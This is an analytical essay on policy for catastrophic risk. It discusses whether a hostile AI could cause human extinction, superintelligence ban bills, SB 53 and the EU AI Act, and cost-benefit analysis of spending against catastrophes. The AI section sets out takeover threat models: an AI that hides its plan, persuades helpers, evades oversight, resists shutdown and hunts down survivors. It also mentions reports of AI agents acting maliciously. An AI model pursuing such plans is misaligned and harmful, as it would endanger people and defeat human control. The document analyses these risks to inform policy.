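The non-profit ProEquip is working towards a stockpile of protective equipment for essential workers in the United States. Snyder-Beattie's colleagues want at least three countries, with 500 million people between them, to have enough protective equipment for six months by the end of 2027. About 160 people in the world work full-time on preventing biological extinction, and only about ten of them work on mirror life.

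Work on the buildings is further behind. In rough trials with tape and towels, researchers achieved about a 30-fold reduction in the particles that are hardest to filter. The current goal, also set for the end of 2027, is for untrained families to achieve a 1,000-fold reduction for a week using instructions that experts have checked.

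## A ban on superintelligent AI, and laws on AI catastrophes of any size

A hostile artificial intelligence (AI) might hunt down the people a pandemic would miss. People who otherwise favour broad measures therefore often make an exception for AI. Some legislators now want a law aimed at superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking.

By the superforecasters' 2022 estimates, extinction accounts for 18% of the chance of an AI catastrophe but only about 2% of the chance of a nuclear one. They thought an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors, but they were much less confident of this than they were for a nuclear catastrophe.

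This makes q matter less for AI. If q is 2%, meaning that humanity fails to recover from 2% of survivable catastrophes, those catastrophes make up about half of the existential risk from nuclear war but only about 8% of the existential risk from AI. Someone who cares only about the distant future could therefore ignore survivable AI disasters and overlook very little of the existential risk from AI.

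### Why a hostile AI might leave no survivors

In the passage on human adaptability that Beckstead quotes, Muehlhauser makes an exception for AI, because a superintelligence could recognize survivors as a threat to its goals and seek them out. Most hazards weaken as people die off. A virus runs out of hosts, fallout decays, and soot falls out of the sky. But an AI trying to eliminate everyone who could interfere with it would have an easier task as the number of survivors fell.

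The argument depends on the AI having goals that people obstruct, and on its being able to act throughout the world without them. It also assumes that the AI wouldn't settle for control. A superintelligence that could easily contain a few million scattered farmers might have no reason to kill them. (If they could never regain control of their future, that would still be an existential catastrophe, so for AI a forecast of extinction alone probably understates p2.)

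Beckstead partly agrees. He leaves AI out of the rough calculation behind his dual focus and says his case is most debatable there. But he also suggests that people deliberately misusing advanced AI is arguably a more likely disaster than an AI with the wrong values causing extinction. A dictator who used AI to run a war or a police state might kill hundreds of millions of people, or permanently entrench a bad government, without threatening the species. How exceptional AI is therefore depends on whether one worries more about AI with the wrong values or about people misusing it.

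### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025, three researchers at RAND, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tested the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try to, and they didn't count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

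They looked at three tools an AI might use:

| Tool | What the team found | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Firing all 12,000 or so warheads would probably leave survivors | Too few warheads to target everyone or irradiate all farmland, and less soot than the dinosaurs' asteroid produced |
| Engineered diseases | A plausible extinction threat | A disease that kills 99.99% of people leaves over 800,000, and the AI would have to reach groups that had isolated themselves |
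| Powerful greenhouse gases | A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable | The AI would have to make the gases on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years, and the amount needed is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND team calling this a "true extinction threat" and a potential refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it was unclear what AI would add to the scheme. The team couldn't tell whether disease was likely to cause extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

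In every scenario, the AI would have to aim at extinction, since none of these plans could succeed by accident. It would also need control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants. It would have to persuade people to help it and hide its plan for long enough. Finally, it would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still need to find the last survivors after the power companies had stopped working.

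Muehlhauser's argument depends on the last requirement. An AI that needs people to repair its power lines would destroy itself by killing them. Until robots can do that work, an AI disaster is much more likely to leave survivors, so AI looks more like the other hazards. Someone who expects capable robots soon can accept all of RAND's findings and still treat AI as an exception.

The study also has gaps that probably make extinction look harder than it is. It covers tools that people already understand, but those who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to invent new ones. The researchers examined each tool separately, though they acknowledge that a capable enemy might combine them, for instance by releasing a disease and then bombing the survivors. They also did not estimate a probability. They found that extinction is possible but very difficult, and their judgement of its difficulty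 depends as much on human abilities as on the task.

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. But Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. And a finding about one year's systems is weak evidence about the next year's.

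Vermeer doesn't want to shut down AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends having fewer nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases, watching for new diseases and funding AI safety research. The first three would take weapons away from everybody, including a hostile AI, so most of his recommendations are broad measures even though his study is concerned only with extinction.

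### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026 to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI. A one-page summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of what the bill would ban. The first covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government.

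The first definition sets a lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests, since a system that only equalled people across many tasks would meet it. The second is closer to the existential danger but would be hard to apply, because nobody could prove conclusively that an AI can disempower humanity until it had done so.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules. Companies would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their lifecycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as overriding a shutdown command. People who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The summary compares the prison term to the penalties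 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The most far-reaching part of the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor characteristic, even for use inside their own company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

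The libertarian magazine Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors themselves said when they announced the bill that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. Reason also complains that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

As the objection shows, any ban of this kind faces a dilemma. If the ban applies only to finished superintelligence, inspectors may arrive too late to enforce it. If it applies earlier, it also covers useful products that have never hurt anyone, so the law affects far more than existential risk. Scientists face the same problem with mirror bacteria, but nobody sells those, whereas companies already sell AI with some of the listed traits.

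The bill hasn't moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers. That will make hearings and votes easier to get, but it would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has resisted calls for more oversight of AI (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Lawmakers in Britain have a similar aim, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026).

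### Casar's narrower bill

In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs even better AI. He told an interviewer that Congress can't let this continue unchecked before people have better control of the situation, and that some Republicans might support a ban.

People who fear extinction have a particular reason to single out this process. If AI does the research, a system could go from manageable to uncontrollable faster than anyone could test it or write rules for it. Part of this is already happening. Reason reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's use in research and development.

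Casar's skinny bill would be narrow, but it would still need to define recursive self-improvement. A programmer who asks a model to fix a bug in training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company with ten thousand agents designing its next model. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. His skinny bill also wouldn't address a terrorist who got help from an existing model, or a superintelligence that people designed without much help from AI.

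### Laws with lower thresholds

Two laws already in force cover AI disasters of many sizes. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have done one of the things the law lists: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

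SB 53 bans almost no technology. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only in-house, where self-improving AI would probably first appear. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

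The threshold of 50 casualties puts a bad chemical attack in the same legal class as human extinction, although extinction would kill 160 million times as many people. A developer can comply by working mainly to prevent the more likely, less deadly incidents. But if dozens of small failures come before a large one, the low threshold also lets regulators learn from them.

The European Union's AI Act has no casualty threshold. It defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU's market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report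 serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Signatories to a voluntary code of practice must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The European rules have more force than California's. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026. It is less clear how far the rules cover a model that a company never sells and uses only for its own research. They don't apply to AI that governments use exclusively for military or national security purposes.

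An American bill from 2025, S. 2938, would cover an even wider range of harms. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill's "adverse AI incidents" include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, deceptive behaviour by a model, and major harm to civil liberties or labour markets. The bill would also have the government prepare options for the most extreme cases, up to nationalization.

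The table compares what the ban and the two laws in force would do about five possible events.

| Event | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SB 53 | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rejects job applicants because of their race | Nothing specific | Nothing | Little, though other parts of the AI Act cover hiring |
| AI puts millions of people out of work | Delay, through the pause | Nothing | Perhaps something, as harm to society as a whole |
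| A model helps a terrorist kill 1,000 people with nerve gas | Prevention, if the pause or the list of traits covers the model | Planning and incident reports | Testing and risk reduction |
| A model acting alone does $2 billion of damage in a cyberattack | Prevention, through the ban on hacking ability | Planning and incident reports | Testing and risk reduction |
| A superintelligence takes control | Prevention, by forbidding anyone to build it | Planning for loss of control | Testing and risk reduction, and possibly withdrawal |

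The value of these measures lies in preventing disasters, so a law's breadth depends on which disasters it makes less likely. None of them would do much for people once a large disaster had begun, because they don't pay for respirators, emergency food or power grids that engineers can restart by hand.

### The case for a law about superintelligence alone

Supporters of a ban argue that nobody can learn to control superintelligence by trial and error if the first error is fatal. Andrea Miotti takes this view in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (*Time*, 2026), which calls on governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A law like SB 53 relies partly on reports of what has gone wrong, which is sensible for hazards that regulators would survive.

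Several people who build AI back the Sanders bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly. Their jobs give them knowledge that outsiders lack, but those who signed a statement of support are not a random sample of their colleagues.

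How much a ban must reduce risk to be justified depends on whose lives are counted. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a ban delays it by ten years, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. Someone who counts only people alive today should then support the ban if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points (60 million out of eight billion). If, as Bostrom argues, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years, a reduction of one in a hundred million would be enough to justify the ban.

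The Sanders bill, however, would make the prohibition permanent. If humanity can't reach most of its potential without superintelligence, a ban that lasted forever would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A future Congress could repeal the law, so this isn't much of an objection to passing it in 2027. Still, someone who follows maxipok should want the ban to end once people know how to build superintelligence safely, while someone content with a long future with roughly present-day technology could want it never to end.

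A ban in one country also achieves little if another country builds the system. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Without such agreements, the ban might let a less careful developer take the lead, and so reduce existential risk by much less than its supporters hope, or even increase it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

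The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because companies and governments adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power. People can limit a very capable system's access, audit what it does and keep the right to switch it off, much as they already do with other dangerous machines.

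They regard catastrophe from a misaligned AI as a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. Since they don't trust anyone's estimate of its probability, they look for policies that would be useful whether or not the pessimists are right. They call this approach resilience, and it includes measures such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and helping defenders use AI to find software flaws before attackers do. SB 53 includes the first two. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, separately argues for resilience as part of a competitive national strategy.

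Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted organizations. They think nonproliferation would be hard to enforce as training becomes cheaper, and harmful if it worked. If only a handful of models were in use, a flaw in one could affect every product built on it. The few companies or officials in control would gain enormous power over everyone else, and outsiders would have fewer tools for studying the risks or defending themselves.

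This matters even to someone who cares only about existential risk, since a permanent tyranny could also be an existential catastrophe. Suppose strict licensing cut the chance of an AI takeover from 3% to 2%, but concentrated so much power that the chance of a lasting dictatorship rose by 0.4 percentage points. The net reduction in risk would then be 0.6 points instead of one. Someone who thinks dictatorship is the more likely danger could reasonably expect the policy to do more harm than good.

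The objection is weaker against a true ban than against licensing, because nobody could use a superintelligence to rule the world if nobody were allowed to build one. Enforcing a ban would still require a strong agency to inspect private laboratories, and that agency might be pressured to exempt the military. Nationalization, which S. 2938 raises as a possibility, would concentrate control much more directly.

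Another reply is that resilience can't help people who are dead. An expert in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) makes this objection to a survey on helping people adapt to AI, because its questions seemed to assume that humanity would survive. The expert expects AI to surpass people in every area in roughly five years unless governments change course, and thinks extinction could then follow quickly.

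This reply depends on facts that Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. METR's estimate is evidence against the expectation of gradual progress, at least inside AI laboratories. It is weaker evidence against their point about adoption, because a model that designs better models still can't maintain a power station. RAND's list of requirements suggests that an AI would need robots, factories and control of physical systems, which spread more slowly than software. People may have years to notice and respond if a takeover requires all those things, but they may have no time if a superintelligence could invent something new that made those things unnecessary.

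The two sides could agree on some measures. Better disease surveillance, secure chemical plants and fewer software flaws would hinder both a hostile AI and human attackers. People who expect superintelligence soon will doubt that such obstacles could hold it for long, but could still accept SB 53's reporting rules as a way to find out how soon it is coming. Vermeer adds that responsible development would also reduce smaller and more certain harms from AI. The two sides disagree mainly about the ban, which would give up benefits that resilience measures would preserve.

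### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to putting extinction first on political grounds. They think frightening stories about the end of the world draw attention away from biased algorithms, misinformation and lost jobs. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. If the critics are right, a campaign against superintelligence does harm that no estimate of extinction risk includes.

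*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through the survey platform Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

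Each participant either saw no headlines or read five, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks from AI, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits. To keep the writing consistent across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

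The table shows the difference in ratings between people who read the existential headlines and people who read none. The adjusted p-value corrects for the large number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a reliable effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
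| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

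The headlines raised people's worry about existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If that worry had displaced others, the ratings for immediate harm would have fallen. Only the rating of impact in the second experiment fell, and the change narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which makes a fall of more than 0.2 points on the ten-point scale unlikely. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

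This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that reading about one danger makes a person care less about another. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the result as support for a general rule that fears about AI reinforce each other. The experiments support that rule less strongly, because most of the increases in concern about immediate harm failed the stricter statistical test.

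The experiments also leave out the decisions where distraction would do the most damage, such as how senators divide their hearing time and how foundations divide their grants. That time and money are limited, whereas a survey participant can rate every danger highly. The participants were volunteers on a survey site, not editors or officials, and they read a few headlines in one sitting rather than following the news for years. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that their question about capability might mix up likelihood and impact, so they later asked about each separately.

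Public opinion may also have changed since 2024. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. When Sanders called for the ban in a Senate speech in early December, he also talked about jobs, privacy, democracy and children's emotional well-being.

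## What a government would fund on ordinary cost-benefit analysis

American agencies have a standard way of deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths, and it gives the distant future almost no weight. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Their chapter appears in a book on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future matter greatly, or most, when we choose what to do. But they think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough, without that view, to justify far more government spending on all three dangers. They argue that this spending would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy of protecting the far future at any price.

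### The value of a statistical life

People often trade money against small risks of death. They buy smoke alarms and bike helmets, and they want higher wages for servicing nuclear reactors. Suppose the average person would pay $700 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in 10,000. Ten thousand such people would pay $7 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists would put the value of a statistical life at $7 million. This is the total people would pay for many small reductions in risk, not the amount a person would accept in exchange for their own life.

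The US Department of Transportation's main estimate of the value of preventing one death was $11.8 million for 2021, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Agencies also discount later benefits, at rates between 2% and 7% a year. At 7%, a life saved ten years from now counts for about half as much as one saved today. Over centuries, discounting leaves future lives with almost no value. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister, points out in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026) that at 5% a year, one life today is worth more than eight billion lives 500 years from now. Few people would accept that, but the problem hardly affects a programme whose benefits arrive within a decade.

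### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, a much higher threshold than the tenth of humanity used in the 2022 forecasting tournament. They use Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to calculate a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

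They propose a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, a national network to look for new germs in wastewater, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The listed costs total about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

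Since the world has fewer than nine billion people, an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least five in nine. The programme therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, and the expected saving is

0.00055 × 330 million = 181,500 American lives.

At $7 million each, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year gives

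$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 = $646 billion,

which is comfortably more than $400 billion. Put another way, the programme costs each American about $1,200 and removes a 1 in 1,800 chance of death, which is worth almost $2,000 to them after discounting. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the programme passes even if nobody else counts.

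These assumptions are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction. The table shows how the result varies. The rows with reductions of 0.02 and 0.05 points are added here to show where the programme fails the cost-benefit test.

| Reduction in risk (percentage points) | Value of a statistical life | Discount rate | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
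|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $7 million | 7% | $323 billion | $0.80 |
| 0.1 | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 | $7 million | 7% | $3.2 trillion | $8 |
| 0.02 | $11.8 million | 3% | $322 billion | $0.80 |
| 0.5 | $11.8 million | 3% | $8.05 trillion | $20 |

None of these figures counts the lives of foreigners, or the lives saved in disasters that kill fewer than five billion people.

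### Outbreaks the size of COVID-19

Shulman and Thornley also make a second argument for pandemic spending, which doesn't depend on forecasting anything unprecedented. They cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would then be worth $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in their programme would cost about $30 billion a year.

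Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, which suggests an annual risk of 1%. At that rate, the measures pay for themselves if they prevent one such pandemic in five, which Shulman and Thornley think they could easily do. If the Center for Global Development is right that there is an even chance of another one within 25 years, the annual risk is about 2.7%, and the measures would need to prevent only one in 14 to pay for themselves.

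This is the strongest part of their case because it relies on a disaster that happened and a cost that economists have estimated. Someone who thinks human extinction is impossible could still accept it. It also covers most of the money, since pandemics account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in listed costs.

### How firm is the tenth of a point?

The rest of the case depends on the assumed reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive from evidence about the individual measures. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the thought experiment only restates the assumption. With their cautious figures, the programme stops being worthwhile if the reduction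 is below about 0.06 percentage points, or one world in 1,600.

The calculation doesn't include the probability of catastrophe, but that probability matters because a programme can't remove more risk than there is. On Ord's estimates, 0.1 percentage points is about an eighteenth of the risk for the decade, which seems modest. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. If they thought a catastrophe that killed five billion people was three times as likely as extinction, the risk per decade would be about 0.4%. The programme would then have to remove a quarter of the risk, which is a lot to expect from wastewater tests and diplomacy.

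A government also has to ask whether each part of the programme is worth its cost. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. If the AI work supplied half of the 0.1-point reduction in risk, it would return $32 per dollar. The other $390 billion would return only about 80 cents per dollar, and a careful budget office would reject most of it. The pandemic measures are worth funding on the COVID-19 calculation, but only because it includes benefits that the main calculation leaves out.

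The result also depends on how lives are valued. Health economists often value a year of healthy life instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit of $412 billion, which barely covers the programme's cost. At $50,000, a traditional American threshold that they consider outdated, the programme as a whole would cost more than it returned, though they believe many of its parts would still be worth funding. Governments could also spend the money on other things. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review in which ordinary measures against disasters returned a median of about $4 per dollar, which is more than the cautious estimate of $1.60 for the programme but less than the $8 it would return if it reduced risk by 0.5 percentage points.

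Some critics doubt that anyone should multiply such uncertain numbers. The same paper reports that Kemp and colleagues consider expected-value analysis insufficient for catastrophic climate change. Richard Posner defended cost-benefit analysis of asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism in a 2004 book, and Parson (2007) critically reviewed his claims in *The Big One*. Leigh accepts that nobody can specify these probabilities as an insurer would, but thinks that abandoning the method would leave governments without a disciplined way to account for the loss. Because the benefit is proportional to the reduction in risk, a government that can't choose between 0.02 and 0.5 points should use a figure near the middle rather than assume the low one, and the programme then passes the cost-benefit test.

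Other economists who apply similar methods to AI get much larger budgets. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from a value of about $10 million per life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could warrant spending 5% of national output every year. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most versions of his model, Jones finds that at least 1% of output a year is justified for AI risk alone, with no weight on future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for the whole decade. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes further: even on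 the very low estimate of danger given by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year. (That model counts consumption for ever, so it doesn't leave future people out.)

All these results hold only if spending can reduce the risk. A person willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death would still be right to refuse to spend the money if nobody knew how to remove that risk.

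### Smaller and poorer countries

The cost-benefit case is strongest for the United States, which is rich and has many people to protect. Britain has about a fifth as many people, and its government values a statistical life at around £2 million. If Britain alone paid for the programme, it would save about 36,000 British lives in expectation, worth roughly $50 billion after discounting, or an eighth of the programme's cost.

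Shulman and Thornley argue that countries can share the cost. On their cautious figures, a measure that cost $1 trillion and reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the cost. But every country benefits whether or not it pays, so, as Leigh notes, each government has reason to hope that others will fund safer laboratories and better disease surveillance. Cost-benefit analysis can show that an agreement would benefit all its members, but that doesn't give any one of them a reason to pay first.

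### Why spending more might add little safety

Someone who thinks the loss of future generations would outweigh everything else would also fund measures that fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley call a government policy based on this view a strong longtermist policy, and describe what it might involve. The government could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies. It could build remote or deep underground colonies whose residents would live permanently cut off from everyone else and train to rebuild civilization. To pay for this, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks.

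Voters would throw out a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley also think it would be wrong to impose such burdens on people for tiny reductions in risk. (Few longtermists ask for anything like it. Ord suggests that the world might eventually spend 1% of its output on existential risk. The $400 billion programme would take about 0.13% of American national income each year.)

They expect that a government wouldn't lose much safety by funding only measures that pass a cost-benefit test, partly because the most effective measures against existential risk, such as AI safety research and early detection of new diseases, already pass. The measures that don't pass are much less effective for the money.

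Measures also overlap, so each one removes less risk once others are in place. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered germ infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The existential risk is then 10% × 10%, or 1%. Suppose also that paying scientists to do safer research would halve the first chance, and a wastewater network would halve the second. Either measure alone would lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points. But once the network has cut the risk to 0.5%, safer research would remove only 0.25 points. A third measure that halved the risk again would remove 0.125 points.

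This is correct for measures that each remove a share of the same risk. Other measures make each other more useful. For example, a month's warning of a new disease is much more useful to a country that has stored masks to hand out. Measures against different hazards, such as a wastewater network and AI safety research, don't make each other less useful. How steeply the returns diminish therefore depends on the particular measures, and Shulman and Thornley illustrate the decline rather than estimate it.

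Whether the extra safety is small also depends on what one compares it with. In Shulman and Thornley's example, the first two measures cut the risk from 1% to 0.25%. If a strong longtermist government then halved it twice more, whatever the cost, it would remove another 0.19 percentage points, a quarter of what the first two measures achieved. By Bostrom's reckoning, though, a 0.19-point reduction is worth delaying space settlement by almost two million years. Someone who accepts his argument can't call that small, but can still agree with Shulman and Thornley on practical grounds, because a policy that no democracy would keep won't reduce the risk.

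### Pure longtermist goods

Some measures would fail a cost-benefit test no matter how well they worked. Shulman and Thornley define pure longtermist goods as those that improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive now, and their main example is refuges. The hypothetical refuge for 100 people described earlier would cost at least $1 billion per life saved, around a hundred times what the Department of Transportation would pay.

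Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can strongly favour existential-only measures that prevent a catastrophe, because they protect people alive now. A ban on making mirror bacteria is one example. If the scientists' warning about these bacteria cut the risk of extinction by half a percentage point, it was worth more than $11 trillion to Americans alone, before discounting. Cost-benefit analysis leaves out existential-only measures that help only after nearly everyone has died, such as refuges and hidden stores of seeds and manuals.

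Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on these measures by what they call altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give to uphold their moral commitments. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should count such amounts, and there are precedents. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on access to buildings for disabled people, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay for others to have access. It noted that even a few pennies each would justify the rule.

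If Americans would give an average of $5 a year for pure longtermist goods, the government could spend

$5 × 330 million = $1.65 billion a year

on them. Shulman and Thornley think this would build extensive refuges. At Horn's price of about $7,700 per person for the materials of a sealed tent, it would buy more than 200,000 places a year.

One objection to counting altruism is that people care about the costs to others as well as the benefits to them, so the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations won't have to pay for today's refuges. Another objection is that people who care can give to charity. But someone may be willing to give $5 only if millions of others do too, since $5 alone builds nothing. A tax can guarantee that everyone contributes.

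### Would people pay?

The $5 figure is an illustration, and Shulman and Thornley hope longtermists will persuade people to give more. They take encouragement from *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which turned Parfit's three outcomes into an experiment. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Anyone who chose the difference between 80% and 100% considered extinction uniquely bad.

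Parfit had correctly guessed that most people would choose the other difference. But the answers changed when the researchers altered the question. Some participants read about zebras instead of humans, and some about a catastrophe that sterilized people instead of killing them. Others read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, or a description of a very long future that would be better than today "in every conceivable way".

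| Version of the question | British sample | American sample | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | – |
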